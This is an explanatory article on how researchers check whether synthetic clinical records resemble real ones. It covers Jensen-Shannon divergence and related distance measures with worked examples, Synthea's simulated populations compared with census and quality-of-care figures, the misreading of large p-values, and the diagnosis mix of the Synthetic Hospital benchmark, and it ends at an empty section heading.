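# Checking whether synthetic clinical records match real ones

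## Synthetic clinical records and how their similarity to real ones is measured

Synthetic clinical records are artificial patient files containing ages, diagnoses, test results or doctors' notes that describe no actual person. Researchers use them to train medical AI systems, test hospital software, teach, and give outsiders data to work with when the real records cannot leave the hospital. The program or model that produces them is called a generator.

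People who publish a synthetic dataset usually defend it by comparing it with real data, often one variable at a time, such as patient age, note length or diagnosis. They then summarize each comparison as a number, commonly the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A low value is fairly easy to reach and very easy to read too much into. How much it matters depends on which real data were used, how coarse the categories were and what the dataset is for.

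### What a patient's file holds and why hospitals rarely share it

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital file. It usually contains demographic details, medical history, vital signs, laboratory tests, prescriptions, procedures, diagnoses and outcomes, according to Ghosheh, Li and Zhu (2022) in *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records*. Some of this fits in a table with one value per patient, such as sex, and some is a series over time, such as blood pressure readings in intensive care. Records have many gaps because staff skip tests they see no need for, machines fail and patients miss visits. One person's history is also often split across different systems at different institutions, as Fragkouli, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) point out in *An ELIXIR scoping review on domain-specific evaluation metrics for synthetic data*.

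Privacy laws, mainly the American health privacy act known as HIPAA and the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, prevent hospitals from sharing most real clinical records. The older workaround is to de-identify the records by removing names and addresses, adding noise to birth dates, and merging values into broader groups. Goncalves, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*, explain that a de-identified record may identify nobody on its own but still identify someone once an outsider links it to another dataset, such as a social media profile. Heavier masking can make the data less useful. According to Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues, in *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, anonymizing records with many variables can leave them nearly unusable for research.

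MIMIC, a family of de-identified hospital datasets from Boston, made real records widely available, and much of the field relies on it. It is therefore often the reference dataset, meaning the real data against which researchers compare synthetic records. MIMIC has its own peculiarities, though. For example, Ghosheh and colleagues mention work on MIMIC-III, one release in the family, in which as much as 74% of the data was missing. A generator that closely matches MIMIC has matched the patients and recording habits of one place, which is narrower than matching patients in general.

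### Three ways to make a synthetic record

The oldest approach uses no patient files, so it cannot leak them. Developers write rules for how people age, fall ill and receive treatment, take the probabilities from public health statistics and clinical guidelines, and run a program that simulates one life at a time. Synthea, an open-source simulator, works along these lines. Goncalves and colleagues note that experts must curate the rules by hand, and that rules for one group of diseases do not carry over easily to another.

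Most recent research instead trains a model on real records to estimate how often values occur and which values go together, then draws new records from that estimate. A Bayesian network, for example, stores a table of probabilities for each variable given a few others, such as the chance of a tumour grade given its site. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into candidate records, and the discriminator estimates whether each record is real or synthetic. Training improves the discriminator at telling them apart and the generator at producing records that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. A typical fault of GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different inputs to a small set of outputs, so whole kinds of patient are missing from the synthetic records. GANs made up 16 of the 49 generation methods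 that Kaabachi and colleagues found. They were also the most frequent choice in the 37 applied studies reviewed in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* (Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026).

The newest way to create synthetic records is to prompt a general-purpose language model. For example, a user can request a discharge summary for a 70-year-old woman with heart failure, and the model writes one from its general training, without the user supplying any patient data. If developers first fine-tune the model on hospital notes, it carries the same risk of leaking patient data as other generators trained on such data. The approach has spread quickly. *Synthetic data in rheumatology*, a review of 228 studies, counted 23 that used language models, compared with 27 that used GANs and 11 that used rule-based simulators.

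How synthetic records are generated also determines how the result of a similarity check can be interpreted. For a model trained on patient data, the obvious reference dataset is the records it learned from. A simulator or a prompted language model has no obvious reference, so the evaluator has to choose one. A mismatch may then mean that the generator produces unrealistic records, or that the chosen dataset describes different patients.

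### Fidelity, utility and privacy

Evaluations of synthetic data usually cover three properties. Fidelity is statistical resemblance to the reference data. Utility is how well the synthetic data work for a stated task. Privacy is how little they reveal about the people in the original records.

Papers use different terms for the statistical resemblance between synthetic and real records. Vallevik, Babic and colleagues (2024), in *Can I trust my fake data*, call it "similarity", while Kaabachi and colleagues call it "broad utility". Miletic and Sariyar (2025), in *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, classify the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a measure of "descriptive utility". A paper that reports high utility may therefore have shown only that some histograms of the synthetic and real data look alike.

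The standard test of utility in the narrower sense is "train on synthetic, test on real", or TSTR. A researcher trains a model on synthetic records, for instance to predict which patients will die in hospital, and tests it on real records. The baseline is the same kind of model trained on real records. Vallevik and colleagues warn against comparing training sets of very different sizes, because a model trained on a large synthetic set may score better only because the set is larger.

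Researchers sometimes reverse the test, training on real records and testing on synthetic ones. A good score on this test and a poor TSTR score suggest that the synthetic records are individually realistic but too similar to each other. Training and testing on synthetic data is a weak check, because the same errors can appear in both the training and test sets. Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues make this point in *Metrics That Matter* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods for synthetic tables.

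Privacy tests simulate attacks. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. If a generator was trained only on patients with a particular disease, an insurer who learns that a client's record was used also learns that the client has the disease. In attribute inference, the attacker knows a few facts about someone and uses the synthetic data to guess others. Neither test can certify a dataset as safe. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* concludes that no robust and objective method exists for deciding when synthetic data count as anonymous.

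Fidelity conflicts with privacy. A generator that copied its training records word for word would have perfect fidelity but protect no one's privacy. Kaabachi and colleagues found that some studies use similarity to real records to judge both utility and privacy, even though greater similarity is good for utility but bad for privacy.

Synthetic records can statistically resemble real ones and still be medically unsound. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* places statistical resemblance at the bottom of six layers. The other five, in ascending order, are biological plausibility, faithfulness to real clinical states, performance of models trained on the data, generalization to other institutions, and any effect on clinical decisions. Success at the bottom layer does not guarantee success at the ones above.

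### How often researchers check similarity, and what they leave out

Nearly all studies check similarity. Miletic and Sariyar reviewed 115 studies of health data over time and found that 96% compared descriptive statistics. Vallevik and colleagues recorded 616 uses of metrics in 94 articles on synthetic medical tables. Similarity metrics accounted for 288 of those uses and appeared in 78 articles, and 63 articles compared variables one at a time. Kaabachi and colleagues reviewed 73 studies from 2018 to July 2024 and counted 153 uses of similarity metrics, 63 of task-specific metrics and three of fairness metrics.

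It would be wrong to conclude that nobody tests usefulness. Prediction tests appear in 86% of Miletic and Sariyar's studies, and 71 of Vallevik's 94 articles measured performance on some later task. The gaps lie elsewhere:

- Only 30% of the studies in Miletic and Sariyar's review checked whether a statistical analysis, such as a regression, would reach the same conclusion on synthetic data as on real data.
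- Six of Vallevik's 94 articles looked at fairness between groups of patients, and none tested a resulting AI tool in a clinic.
- Fewer than half of the 67 studies in Kaabachi's review that offered synthetic data as a privacy measure evaluated privacy at all. The review's text gives 31, while its flow chart adds up to 27.
- In the review by Castagno and colleagues, which covered studies that put synthetic data to a clinical use, 34 of 37 relied on internal validation alone.

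These reviews cover different kinds of data and count different things, so their percentages can't be combined. In all of them, tests of resemblance are the most common, followed closely by tests of prediction, while fairness checks and clinical testing are much less common.

There is no agreed set of measures. Fragkouli and colleagues collected 156 metrics from six fields of the life sciences, including electronic health records, and found that 142 of them appeared in only one field. They suspect that a long list of metrics in a field may reflect fragmentation rather than maturity.

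### Marginal and joint distributions

A marginal distribution shows how often each value of one variable occurs, ignoring all other variables. "Half the patients are men" and "one patient in ten is pregnant" both describe marginal distributions. A joint distribution shows how often each combination of values occurs. For sex and pregnancy, the combinations are pregnant women, women who are not pregnant, men who are not pregnant, and pregnant men, of whom there should be none.

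The marginals do not determine the joint distribution. Suppose a dataset has 100 real patients, 50 men and 50 women, and ten of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column at random still leaves 50 men and ten pregnancies, but on average five of the pregnant patients are now men. As a baseline, Goncalves and colleagues built a generator that draws each variable separately from its real marginal distribution, so it reproduces the marginals but loses the dependencies between variables.

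A thorough evaluation tests similarity at several levels. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* uses separate tests for single variables, correlations between pairs, the joint distribution and records that break clinical rules. Even the tests for pairs can mislead. Achterberg and colleagues cite work in which generators that could not learn any relation between variables scored very highly on a popular correlation metric.

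Many papers compare only the marginal distributions, partly because the joint distribution is very hard to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no diagnoses allow 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, and most will never occur in a hospital's data. Achterberg and colleagues describe estimating the probability of each combination as a problem as complex as building the generator. Researchers can instead train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones and treat its success as a sign of mismatch, but the result then depends on how good the classifier is.

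### The Jensen-Shannon divergence, step by step

Suppose a real dataset has 20% of its patients in the youngest of three age groups, 50% in the middle group and 30% in the oldest. The synthetic dataset has 10%, 50% and 40%. Call the real distribution P and the synthetic one Q.

The starting point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* traces to the statisticians S. Kullback and R. A. Leibler and the problem of telling two populations apart:

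KL(P, Q) = sum over all categories i of P(i) × log₂( P(i) / Q(i) )

The measure is a sum over categories, in which each term is the real share multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the real share to the synthetic share. If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm and the sum are 0. Otherwise the sum is positive. It is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

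KL divergence is not symmetric. In the example, KL(P, Q) is about 0.075 bits and KL(Q, P) is about 0.066. A worse problem is that it can be infinite. If the generator never produced a patient in the youngest group, the formula would divide 20% by zero. Medical data are prone to this problem because a synthetic dataset of modest size will easily miss some rare diagnosis, and a single missing category makes the whole result infinite.

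Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced a family of measures that do not have this defect. The remedy is to compare each distribution with the average of the two instead of comparing them with each other. Call the average M. In each category M is half the real share plus half the synthetic share:

M(i) = ½ P(i) + ½ Q(i)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is then

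JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The JSD is symmetric, because swapping P and Q doesn't change its value. It is also always finite. M(i) includes half of P(i), so P(i)/M(i) is at most 2, and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. The same holds for Q. Each half of the formula is therefore at most 1 bit before weighting, and the JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no category. In nats, the maximum is about 0.693.

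For the three age groups, M is 15%, 50% and 35%. The middle group contributes nothing, because all three distributions give it 50%. That leaves:

- KL(P, M) = 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.15) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.35) ≈ 0.0830 − 0.0667 = 0.0163
- KL(Q, M) = 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.15) + 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.35) ≈ −0.0585 + 0.0771 = 0.0186

Half of each, added together, gives a JSD of about 0.017 bits, or 0.012 nats.

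If a fair coin decides whether a patient is drawn from the real or the synthetic dataset, the JSD in bits is the average amount of information that the patient's age group gives about which dataset was chosen. A JSD of 1 bit would mean that the age group always identifies the dataset, while 0.017 bits means that it gives almost no information.

The square root of the JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, here about 0.13. Mathematicians like it because going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. But it confuses readers, because Achterberg and colleagues use the letters JSD for the distance, while many others use them for the divergence. *CLEO closed loop framework for synthesizing medical privacy preserving tabular data* reports one minus the divergence, so higher scores are better. The same pair of age distributions could appear in print as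 0.017, 0.012, 0.13, 0.11 (the square root in nats) or 0.98. A reported JSD is hard to compare with any other unless the report states the logarithm base and whether the value is a square root.

The JSD depends just as much on the choice of categories. Merging the youngest and middle groups, so that the comparison is 70/30 against 60/40, lowers the JSD from 0.017 to 0.008 bits even though no patient has changed. Merging categories can never raise the JSD and usually lowers it. Ages and text lengths have no natural categories, so whoever computes the JSD from a histogram must choose the bin edges.

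A small JSD can also hide serious errors. If the generator omits the youngest group, a fifth of the real population, and produces 0%, 60% and 40%, the JSD is 0.11 bits, still near the bottom of the scale. In the earlier example of shuffled pregnancies, the JSD is 0 for sex and pregnancy measured separately. Computed on the four combinations of sex and pregnancy, it is about 0.033 bits, even though one patient in twenty in the dataset is a pregnant man.

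### Other measures of distance

Four other measures appear regularly in the same papers, and the age example gives a value for each.

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For categories, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.10 here. Someone who sees only a patient's age group can therefore correctly guess whether the record is real or synthetic at most 55% of the time.

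The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities, which makes it more sensitive to rare values. It runs from 0 to 1 and comes to about 0.11 in the example. A multivariate version compares several variables at once.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance, across all patients, that patients would have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if the only difference is that a tenth of the patients are two age groups older, the distance is 0.2 age-group widths.

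The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, here 0.10, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of patients at or below each value.

Unlike the JSD, the last two depend on the order of the values. A generator that changes 30-year-olds' ages to 40 can have the same JSD as one that changes them to 90, but the second will have a much larger Wasserstein distance.

Achterberg and colleagues showed in an experiment that different kinds of mismatch can produce nearly the same score on a single measure. They drew samples of 1,000 from simple bell-shaped distributions and built five kinds of mismatch between "real" and "synthetic" data, each tuned to a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.36 (a divergence of about 0.13). They then computed the other measures, averaging over 20 runs.

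| Fault in the synthetic data | Jensen-Shannon distance | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution shifted | 0.360 | 0.987 | 0.346 | 0.115 |
| A peak that the real data lack | 0.363 | 0.473 | 0.308 | 0.110 |
| A real peak missing | 0.364 | 2.148 | 0.310 | 0.113 |
| Too spread out | 0.363 | 0.453 | 0.177 | 0.061 |
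| Too narrow | 0.359 | 3.739 | 0.177 | 0.061 |

In a synthetic hospital dataset, a missing peak could mean that a group of real patients has been left out, and an extra peak could mean that a group has been invented. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the same for both faults. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is more than four times as large for a missing peak as for an invented one, but it hardly distinguishes an invented peak from data that are too spread out. The last two columns clearly distinguish those two faults, though no column distinguishes all five.

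### Why there is no cut-off for "similar"

The formulas set the bounds of the JSD but not how small it must be for two datasets to count as similar. Its value depends on the number of categories, and even two random samples of the same real data differ a little by chance. Researchers who want a target have to set one themselves. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*, for example, sets targets of at least 0.90 for the correlation score and zero for records that break clinical rules, but gives no threshold for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, where lower is better. Achterberg and colleagues argue that no single set of metrics is valid everywhere and that the choice should depend on the data and the purpose.

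Whether synthetic records are similar enough to real ones depends on their purpose. In the age example, the oldest group makes up 40% of the synthetic patients but 30% of the real ones, and the JSD is 0.017. This difference is harmless when testing whether a hospital's booking system accepts every date of birth. But a planner who used the same records to estimate how many beds the oldest patients will need would order a third too many.

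## Age groups: Synthea's simulated patients compared with the population of California

The MITRE Corporation, an American not-for-profit, develops Synthea, an open-source simulator that builds patients from rules. Its users mostly teach, build prototypes and test hospital software, and according to *PySynthea* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), they value freedom from legal restrictions more than exact statistics. Others want to use Synthea for research, where it matters whether the simulated patients resemble a real population.

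### How Synthea simulates a patient

A Synthea run starts with census figures for a region. According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, the program uses them to draw each person's sex, race and target age at random. It then simulates each person's life independently, from birth to death or the present day.

Synthea simulates illness with disease modules, which are flow charts of states. Every simulated person enters each module at birth. Some states control timing: a "delay" makes the person wait for a period, and a "guard" holds the person until some condition is true. Others add an entry to the patient's record, such as the onset of a disease or an operation. After each state, the person moves to a single next state, or to one of several chosen either at random with set probabilities or by a rule. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) gives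 the example of childhood ear infections. The chance of an infection depends on the child's age, an infection leads to a visit, and the visit leads to an antibiotic or a painkiller with certain probabilities.

Synthea began with the ten most common reasons for seeing a primary care doctor and the ten conditions that caused the most lost years of life. Its wiki now lists more than 90 modules, though rarer diseases may be missing. Routine care makes up much of the record. In a Synthea population examined in *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), 56.8% of diagnoses fell in the ICD-10 chapter for check-ups and other contacts with health services.

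A module can be medically sensible and still produce the wrong number of cases. In *Leveraging Generative AI to Enhance Synthea Module Development*, Kramer, Mathur and colleagues (2025) used language models to draft new modules at MITRE. They checked each draft's syntax and whether it agreed with a written profile of the disease. They also describe a third check, of how common the disease is in the simulated population, but did not carry it out.

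Synthea bases its patients' ages on the census, so comparing them with the census mainly tests whether the software works as intended. The simulation generates diseases and hospital stays, so comparing those with real figures is a harder test.

### The California comparison

In 2024, Wagner and Blacketer generated 1,162,848 patients for *Evaluating Synthea*, specifying only that the patients live in California. They compared these patients with Census Bureau estimates, the state's hospital statistics and federal figures on heart disease and high blood pressure.

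Their measure was the standardized mean difference (SMD), which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread between individuals. For a quantity such as age, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the usual formula is

SMD = |m₁ − m₂| / √( (s₁² + s₂²) / 2 )

For a share, such as the proportion of women, it is

SMD = |p₁ − p₂| / √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 2 )

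Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, applied the measure to heart attack patients in Ontario. Patients discharged with a statin prescription were 63.4 years old on average, and those discharged without one were 68.1. The standard deviation was about 13 years, so the 4.7-year gap gives an SMD of about 0.36, or 36%.

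Wagner and Blacketer chose their own limits for similarity, calling an SMD of up to 8% "very close", 8% to 30% "moderate" and anything higher "poor". Austin found no consensus on a threshold but noted that some researchers regard 10% as a meaningful imbalance, so the "moderate" range extends to three times that value.

| Comparison with California | SMD | Category under the study's cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
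| Sex | 1.94% | Very close |
| Hispanic or not | 2.76% | Very close |
| Black | 1.39% | Very close |
| Asian | 5.18% | Very close |
| White | 34.13% | Poor |
| Other races | 53.20% | Poor |
| Birth year, average without the oldest group | 7.76% | Very close |
| Birth year, oldest group | 116.96% | Poor |
| Coronary heart disease, county average | 3.59% | Very close |
| High blood pressure, county average | 8.9% | Moderate |

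The study does not print its formula for the SMD. If it used the usual one, the result for sex means a gap of about one percentage point, and an SMD of 34% means a gap of about 17 points for a group that makes up around half the population. The 17-point gap is surprisingly large for a program that draws race from the census. Synthea and the Census Bureau may sort people into racial categories differently, but Wagner and Blacketer do not explore the reason.

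The good result for heart disease can hide many missing cases. If 5% of real adults had a disease and only 3.4% of synthetic adults did, nearly a third of the cases would be missing, but the SMD would be just under 8%, which counts as a very close match. Synthea underestimated both heart disease and high blood pressure, and the gaps for high blood pressure were large in some counties.

### What happens when the oldest group is left out

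The average of 7.76% for birth year is just inside the 8% limit, but it excludes the oldest group, which has the worst match at 116.96%. Wagner and Blacketer do not say how many age groups they used, but with the oldest group included, the average would stay below 8% only if there were more than 455 groups. With any ordinary set of five or more groups, including the oldest changes the rating from "very close" to "moderate".

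The figure of 116.96% is hard to interpret. Under the usual formula for shares, an SMD that large requires the oldest group to make up at least 40% of one of the populations. California's share is far lower. If Synthea's share were that high, its other age groups would be so much smaller than California's that their low average SMD would be hard to explain. The figure may instead be a plain percentage difference, which would mean that Synthea produced a little over twice as many of the oldest patients as it should have.

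Dead patients may account for some of the surplus. According to MITRE's *Running Synthea*, the requested population size counts only living patients, and those who die during the simulation are added to that number. The census counts only the living. Wagner and Blacketer do not mention removing the dead, and if they kept them, the oldest group would include many dead people born a century ago.

Leaving out the oldest group is harmless for a study of childhood vaccination, but a study of very old patients would depend on the group that failed the comparison. The JSD can be small even when that group's share is far off. If the oldest group grew from 2% to 4% of the population and all the others shrank in proportion, the JSD would be only about 0.003 bits.

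The hospital figures cannot show whether Synthea's old patients receive a realistic amount of care, because the study compares hospitalizations by year and sex, although one heading refers to age groups. For women the average SMD was 9.64%. For the whole population it was 9.21%, but that average leaves out 2020, the first year of the pandemic, which had the worst value. In 2020 the SMD was 33.64%, and the synthetic and real rates differed by more than ten percentage points.

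Overall rates can also match because two errors cancel. Suppose old people make up 10% of a real population and have a yearly admission rate of 30%, compared with 5% for everyone else. The overall rate is 7.5%. A synthetic population would have the same overall rate if old people made up 20% of it and had an admission rate of only 17.5%, with everyone else still at 5%. Comparing admission rates within age groups would reveal the difference.

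### Realistic ages with unrealistic outcomes

Five years earlier, Chen and colleagues tested whether a population with plausible demographics also has plausible medical outcomes. They used SyntheticMass, a ready-made Synthea population of 1,193,439 simulated Massachusetts residents. Its age groups were close to the real ones. In SyntheticMass, 19.2% were under 18, compared with 21.7% in the state, and 16.3% were 65 or over, compared with 13.8%. The share aged 18 to 64 was 64.5% in both. The JSD across these three groups is about 0.001 bits.

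The researchers then calculated four clinical quality measures, which health authorities and insurers use to judge care, and compared them with published rates.

| Quality measure | SyntheticMass | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date colorectal cancer screening | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Death within 30 days of admission for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
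| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| High blood pressure under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

Screening came close to the national rate, but the other three measures did not, and chance cannot explain the gaps. None of the 241,311 synthetic patients with high blood pressure ever got it under control. Only 207 patients had a joint replacement, and none had a complication. At the Massachusetts rate about six would have, and the probability of seeing none is roughly one in 400. The COPD result is based on three deaths among 409 admissions. A broader definition of COPD admissions raised the death rate to 4.7% in the paper's results table and 5.7% in its abstract. The abstract also gives a lower screening rate, 63%.

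Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers building modules from clinical guidelines, which describe the care patients should receive, whereas quality measures count how often care falls short. A simulator that follows the guidelines can produce screening tests at about the right rate, but it produces complications only if developers add them. In the blood pressure module, high readings apparently could not return to normal. Weight had a similar fault, with 62.6% of the synthetic adults obese compared with 23.3% of adults in California, possibly because simulated patients who gained weight never lost it.

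These results come from an old version of Synthea, with 38 modules, and later versions may have corrected the faults. They still show that a good match on age guarantees little. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* reports that Synthea's developers had found errors in their diabetes patients, including the age at diagnosis and survival.

### Why the order of age groups matters

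Even as a measure of age alone, the JSD does not account for the order of the groups. Suppose a real population has five age groups, from youngest (group 1) to oldest (group 5), with 20% of patients in each. One generator moves 10 percentage points from group 4 to group 5. Another moves 10 percentage points from group 4 to group 1, replacing people near retirement with children. The JSD is the same for both.

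In both cases, one group falls from 20% to 10% and another rises from 20% to 30%. The JSD is the same for both because its formula adds the same terms in a different order. The Wasserstein distance is three times larger in the second case.

| Measure | Group 4 to group 5 | Group 4 to group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.020 bits | 0.020 bits |
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
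| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.1 group widths | 0.3 group widths |
| SMD of the group number | 7% | 21% |

If each group spans 20 years, the Wasserstein distance is 2 years for the move into group 5 and 6 years for the move into group 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic also depends on the order of the groups, but it is the same for both moves because it measures only the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, not how many groups the gap extends across.

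The SMD differs between the two moves because one shifts the average age more than the other. But the SMD also misses some differences, because it compares only averages. For example, it is zero for a population of 50-year-olds and one split equally between 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds.

Distance in years is not always the right measure either. Replacing newborns with two-year-olds would barely change the Wasserstein distance, but it would make a dataset useless for research on neonatal care.

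### Why a high p-value does not show that two distributions are equal

Some researchers, such as Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Patient-Zero*, use a significance test instead of a distance. They tested a system that uses language models to write patient records from medical reference works rather than from real records. The model first writes a standard outline of the disease. A separate procedure then draws the patient's age group, sex, income, smoking status and other traits from preset probabilities, rejecting impossible combinations. Finally, the model writes a patient profile that fits those traits.

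Lai and colleagues compared 200 synthetic patients with 2,000 random draws from their own preset probabilities. They used a chi-square test, which squares the difference between the observed and expected number of patients in each group, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. For age group, the total was 0.82 and the p-value was 0.66. All nine traits had p-values above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the paper labels each one "Aligned".

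As with Synthea and the census, this test mostly checks that the sampling procedure works, because it compares the patients with the probabilities that produced them. Those probabilities may or may not describe a real population.

The p-value would be weak evidence even with an ideal reference dataset. It is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one, assuming that the two distributions are identical and that the test's other assumptions hold. A value of 0.66 therefore means that the result would be unremarkable if the distributions were identical, but it could be just as unremarkable if they differed somewhat. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list the belief that a large p-value supports the tested hypothesis among the common misreadings in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They write that a large p-value often shows only that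 the data cannot distinguish between many competing hypotheses.

A sample of 200 is too small to rule out many such hypotheses. For example, a real population might have 20% of patients in the youngest group, 50% in the middle and 30% in the oldest, while a generator produces 15%, 50% and 35%. The generator's share of the youngest patients is a quarter too low, but a chi-square test on 200 synthetic patients would miss the difference about 57% of the time.

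The result also depends on the number of patients. If 2,000 synthetic patients had shown the same percentages as Patient-Zero's 200, the chi-square total would have been ten times larger, at 8.2, and the age distribution would have failed the test with a p-value of about 0.017. If the generator follows its preset probabilities, the percentages would probably have been closer to them in a larger sample, but a p-value from 200 patients cannot show whether that would happen.

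Lai and colleagues also report the size of the gaps, which is more useful. The total variation distance averaged 0.035 across the nine traits, about as much as chance alone would produce in a sample of 200. They caution in the main text that matching selected probabilities does not make the patients equivalent to a real clinical population, but in the appendix they describe the synthetic group as statistically aligned with the real one.

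The age comparison doesn't show whether the records are useful for training. Training a language model on Patient-Zero's records raised its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 61% to 85%, while training on real records raised it to 83.5%. The test had only 200 questions, so the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The exam score also doesn't measure whether the patients' ages are right.

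Other papers also treat a high p-value as evidence of a match. *Synthetic patient and interview transcript creator* treats a p-value of 0.65 for the age groups of 1,000 synthetic patients as a sign of close alignment. *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?* uses a p-value of 0.9 as evidence that the generator reproduced the age distribution accurately. That paper has better evidence for the average age, because each dataset has more than 4,000 patients and the 95% confidence intervals are 43.7 to 44.7 years for the real patients and 43.8 to 44.8 for the synthetic ones.

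In very large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data* compares 75,660 real records with the same number of synthetic ones. The average ages were 43.3 and 44.8 years, and the standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.078, below the common threshold of 0.1. But the gap in average age is about 15 times its standard error, so a significance test would strongly reject the hypothesis that the averages are equal. In a sample as large as the California one, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the share of women would give a p-value below 0.05.

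Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they check whether treated and untreated patients are comparable. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 papers in leading journals and found that, among the papers that reported a check, most often it was a significance test, despite widespread advice against using them.

A sounder method is to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable for the intended use, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. A hospital planner might accept an error of two percentage points in the share of old patients. With 200 synthetic patients, an observed share of 30% has a margin of error of about six points, so the interval is too wide to fit within that limit. With 20,000 patients, the margin is about 0.6 points.

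## Diagnostic categories: the Synthetic Hospital benchmark compared with its source and with Synthea

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ignores the order of categories, which does no harm here because diagnoses, unlike ages, have no natural order. The choice of reference dataset and the width of the categories matter more. *Synthetic Hospital*, which Christine Park, Valerie Chen and Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University released in September 2026, is useful for studying both because the paper reports the share of every disease group as well as the JSD. The dataset contains 1,268 artificial patients. It is a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing AI models, with tasks such as working out a patient's diagnoses from the notes of several visits.

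### From exam questions to patients

Park and colleagues started with 7,003 practice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These questions typically describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the diagnosis. They used a language model, Kimi 2.5, to list each question's correct diagnosis, the wrong diagnoses among the answer choices, the patient's other conditions, and findings such as symptoms and laboratory values. A program then matched these to standard medical codes.

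A second program, which used no language model, grouped questions that could describe the same person at different times. It could put two questions together only if their patients had the same sex, similar ages and no conflicting smoking or drinking history. Each new question also had to share a diagnosis with at least one question already in the group. A group could contain up to three visits if all its main illnesses were acute, and up to eight if chronic illnesses affected several organ systems. The program dropped 1,401 questions that matched no other question or lacked a stated age and sex. Each of the remaining 5,602 became one patient visit.

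Kimi 2.5 started writing only at this point. It invented a background for each patient, put the visits in order and rewrote the history in the later notes to mention the earlier visits. Most of the clinical detail still comes from the exam questions, as do the correct answers used to score a model's diagnoses.

One of the patients is a 58-year-old man built from three questions that all involve type 2 diabetes and acute kidney injury. He arrives with a perforated appendix, returns eight months later in a diabetic crisis, and is in intensive care with respiratory failure eight months after that. His invented background includes an earlier appendectomy, so his first visit would have to be for a rare inflammation of the appendix stump. Comparing disease frequencies would not reveal this problem.

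### Three comparisons, none with a real hospital

Park and colleagues sorted the diagnoses into the 21 chapters of ICD-10 that appear in their data. They compared the finished patients with the exam questions, and both with a Synthea population of 11,481 simulated Massachusetts residents. They also calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when the chapters have the same order of frequency in two datasets.

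| Comparison | JSD | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Hospital and its source questions | 0.029 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic Hospital and Synthea | 0.326 | 0.70 |
| Source questions and Synthea | 0.436 | Not reported |

The 0.029 means that turning questions into patients did not greatly change the mix of diseases. This comparison checks the software, much like comparing Synthea's ages with the census it draws them from. The chapter for health status and contacts with health services (codes Z00 to Z99), which covers check-ups and similar entries, changed the most. It grew from 2.9% to 9.3% of diagnoses and contributes about 0.013 of the 0.029.

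The 0.326 is the distance between two synthetic datasets. The comparison included no real hospital population, and Synthea is a doubtful substitute for one because its simulated Californians had unrealistically low rates of heart disease and high blood pressure.

A reader also can't work out the distance between Synthetic Hospital and a real hospital from these figures. The square root of the JSD obeys the triangle inequality, so a measured JSD between Synthea and a hospital would limit the possible JSD between Synthetic Hospital and that hospital, but only loosely. If Synthea and the hospital had a JSD of 0.10, the JSD between Synthetic Hospital and the hospital could be from about 0.065 to 0.79.

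It is also unclear which real dataset to compare Synthetic Hospital with. About 55% of its visits are to outpatient clinics, 31% to emergency departments, and 12% are hospital or intensive care stays. MIMIC covers hospital patients, so a high JSD between the two could simply reflect the different kinds of care.

### Recomputing the 0.326

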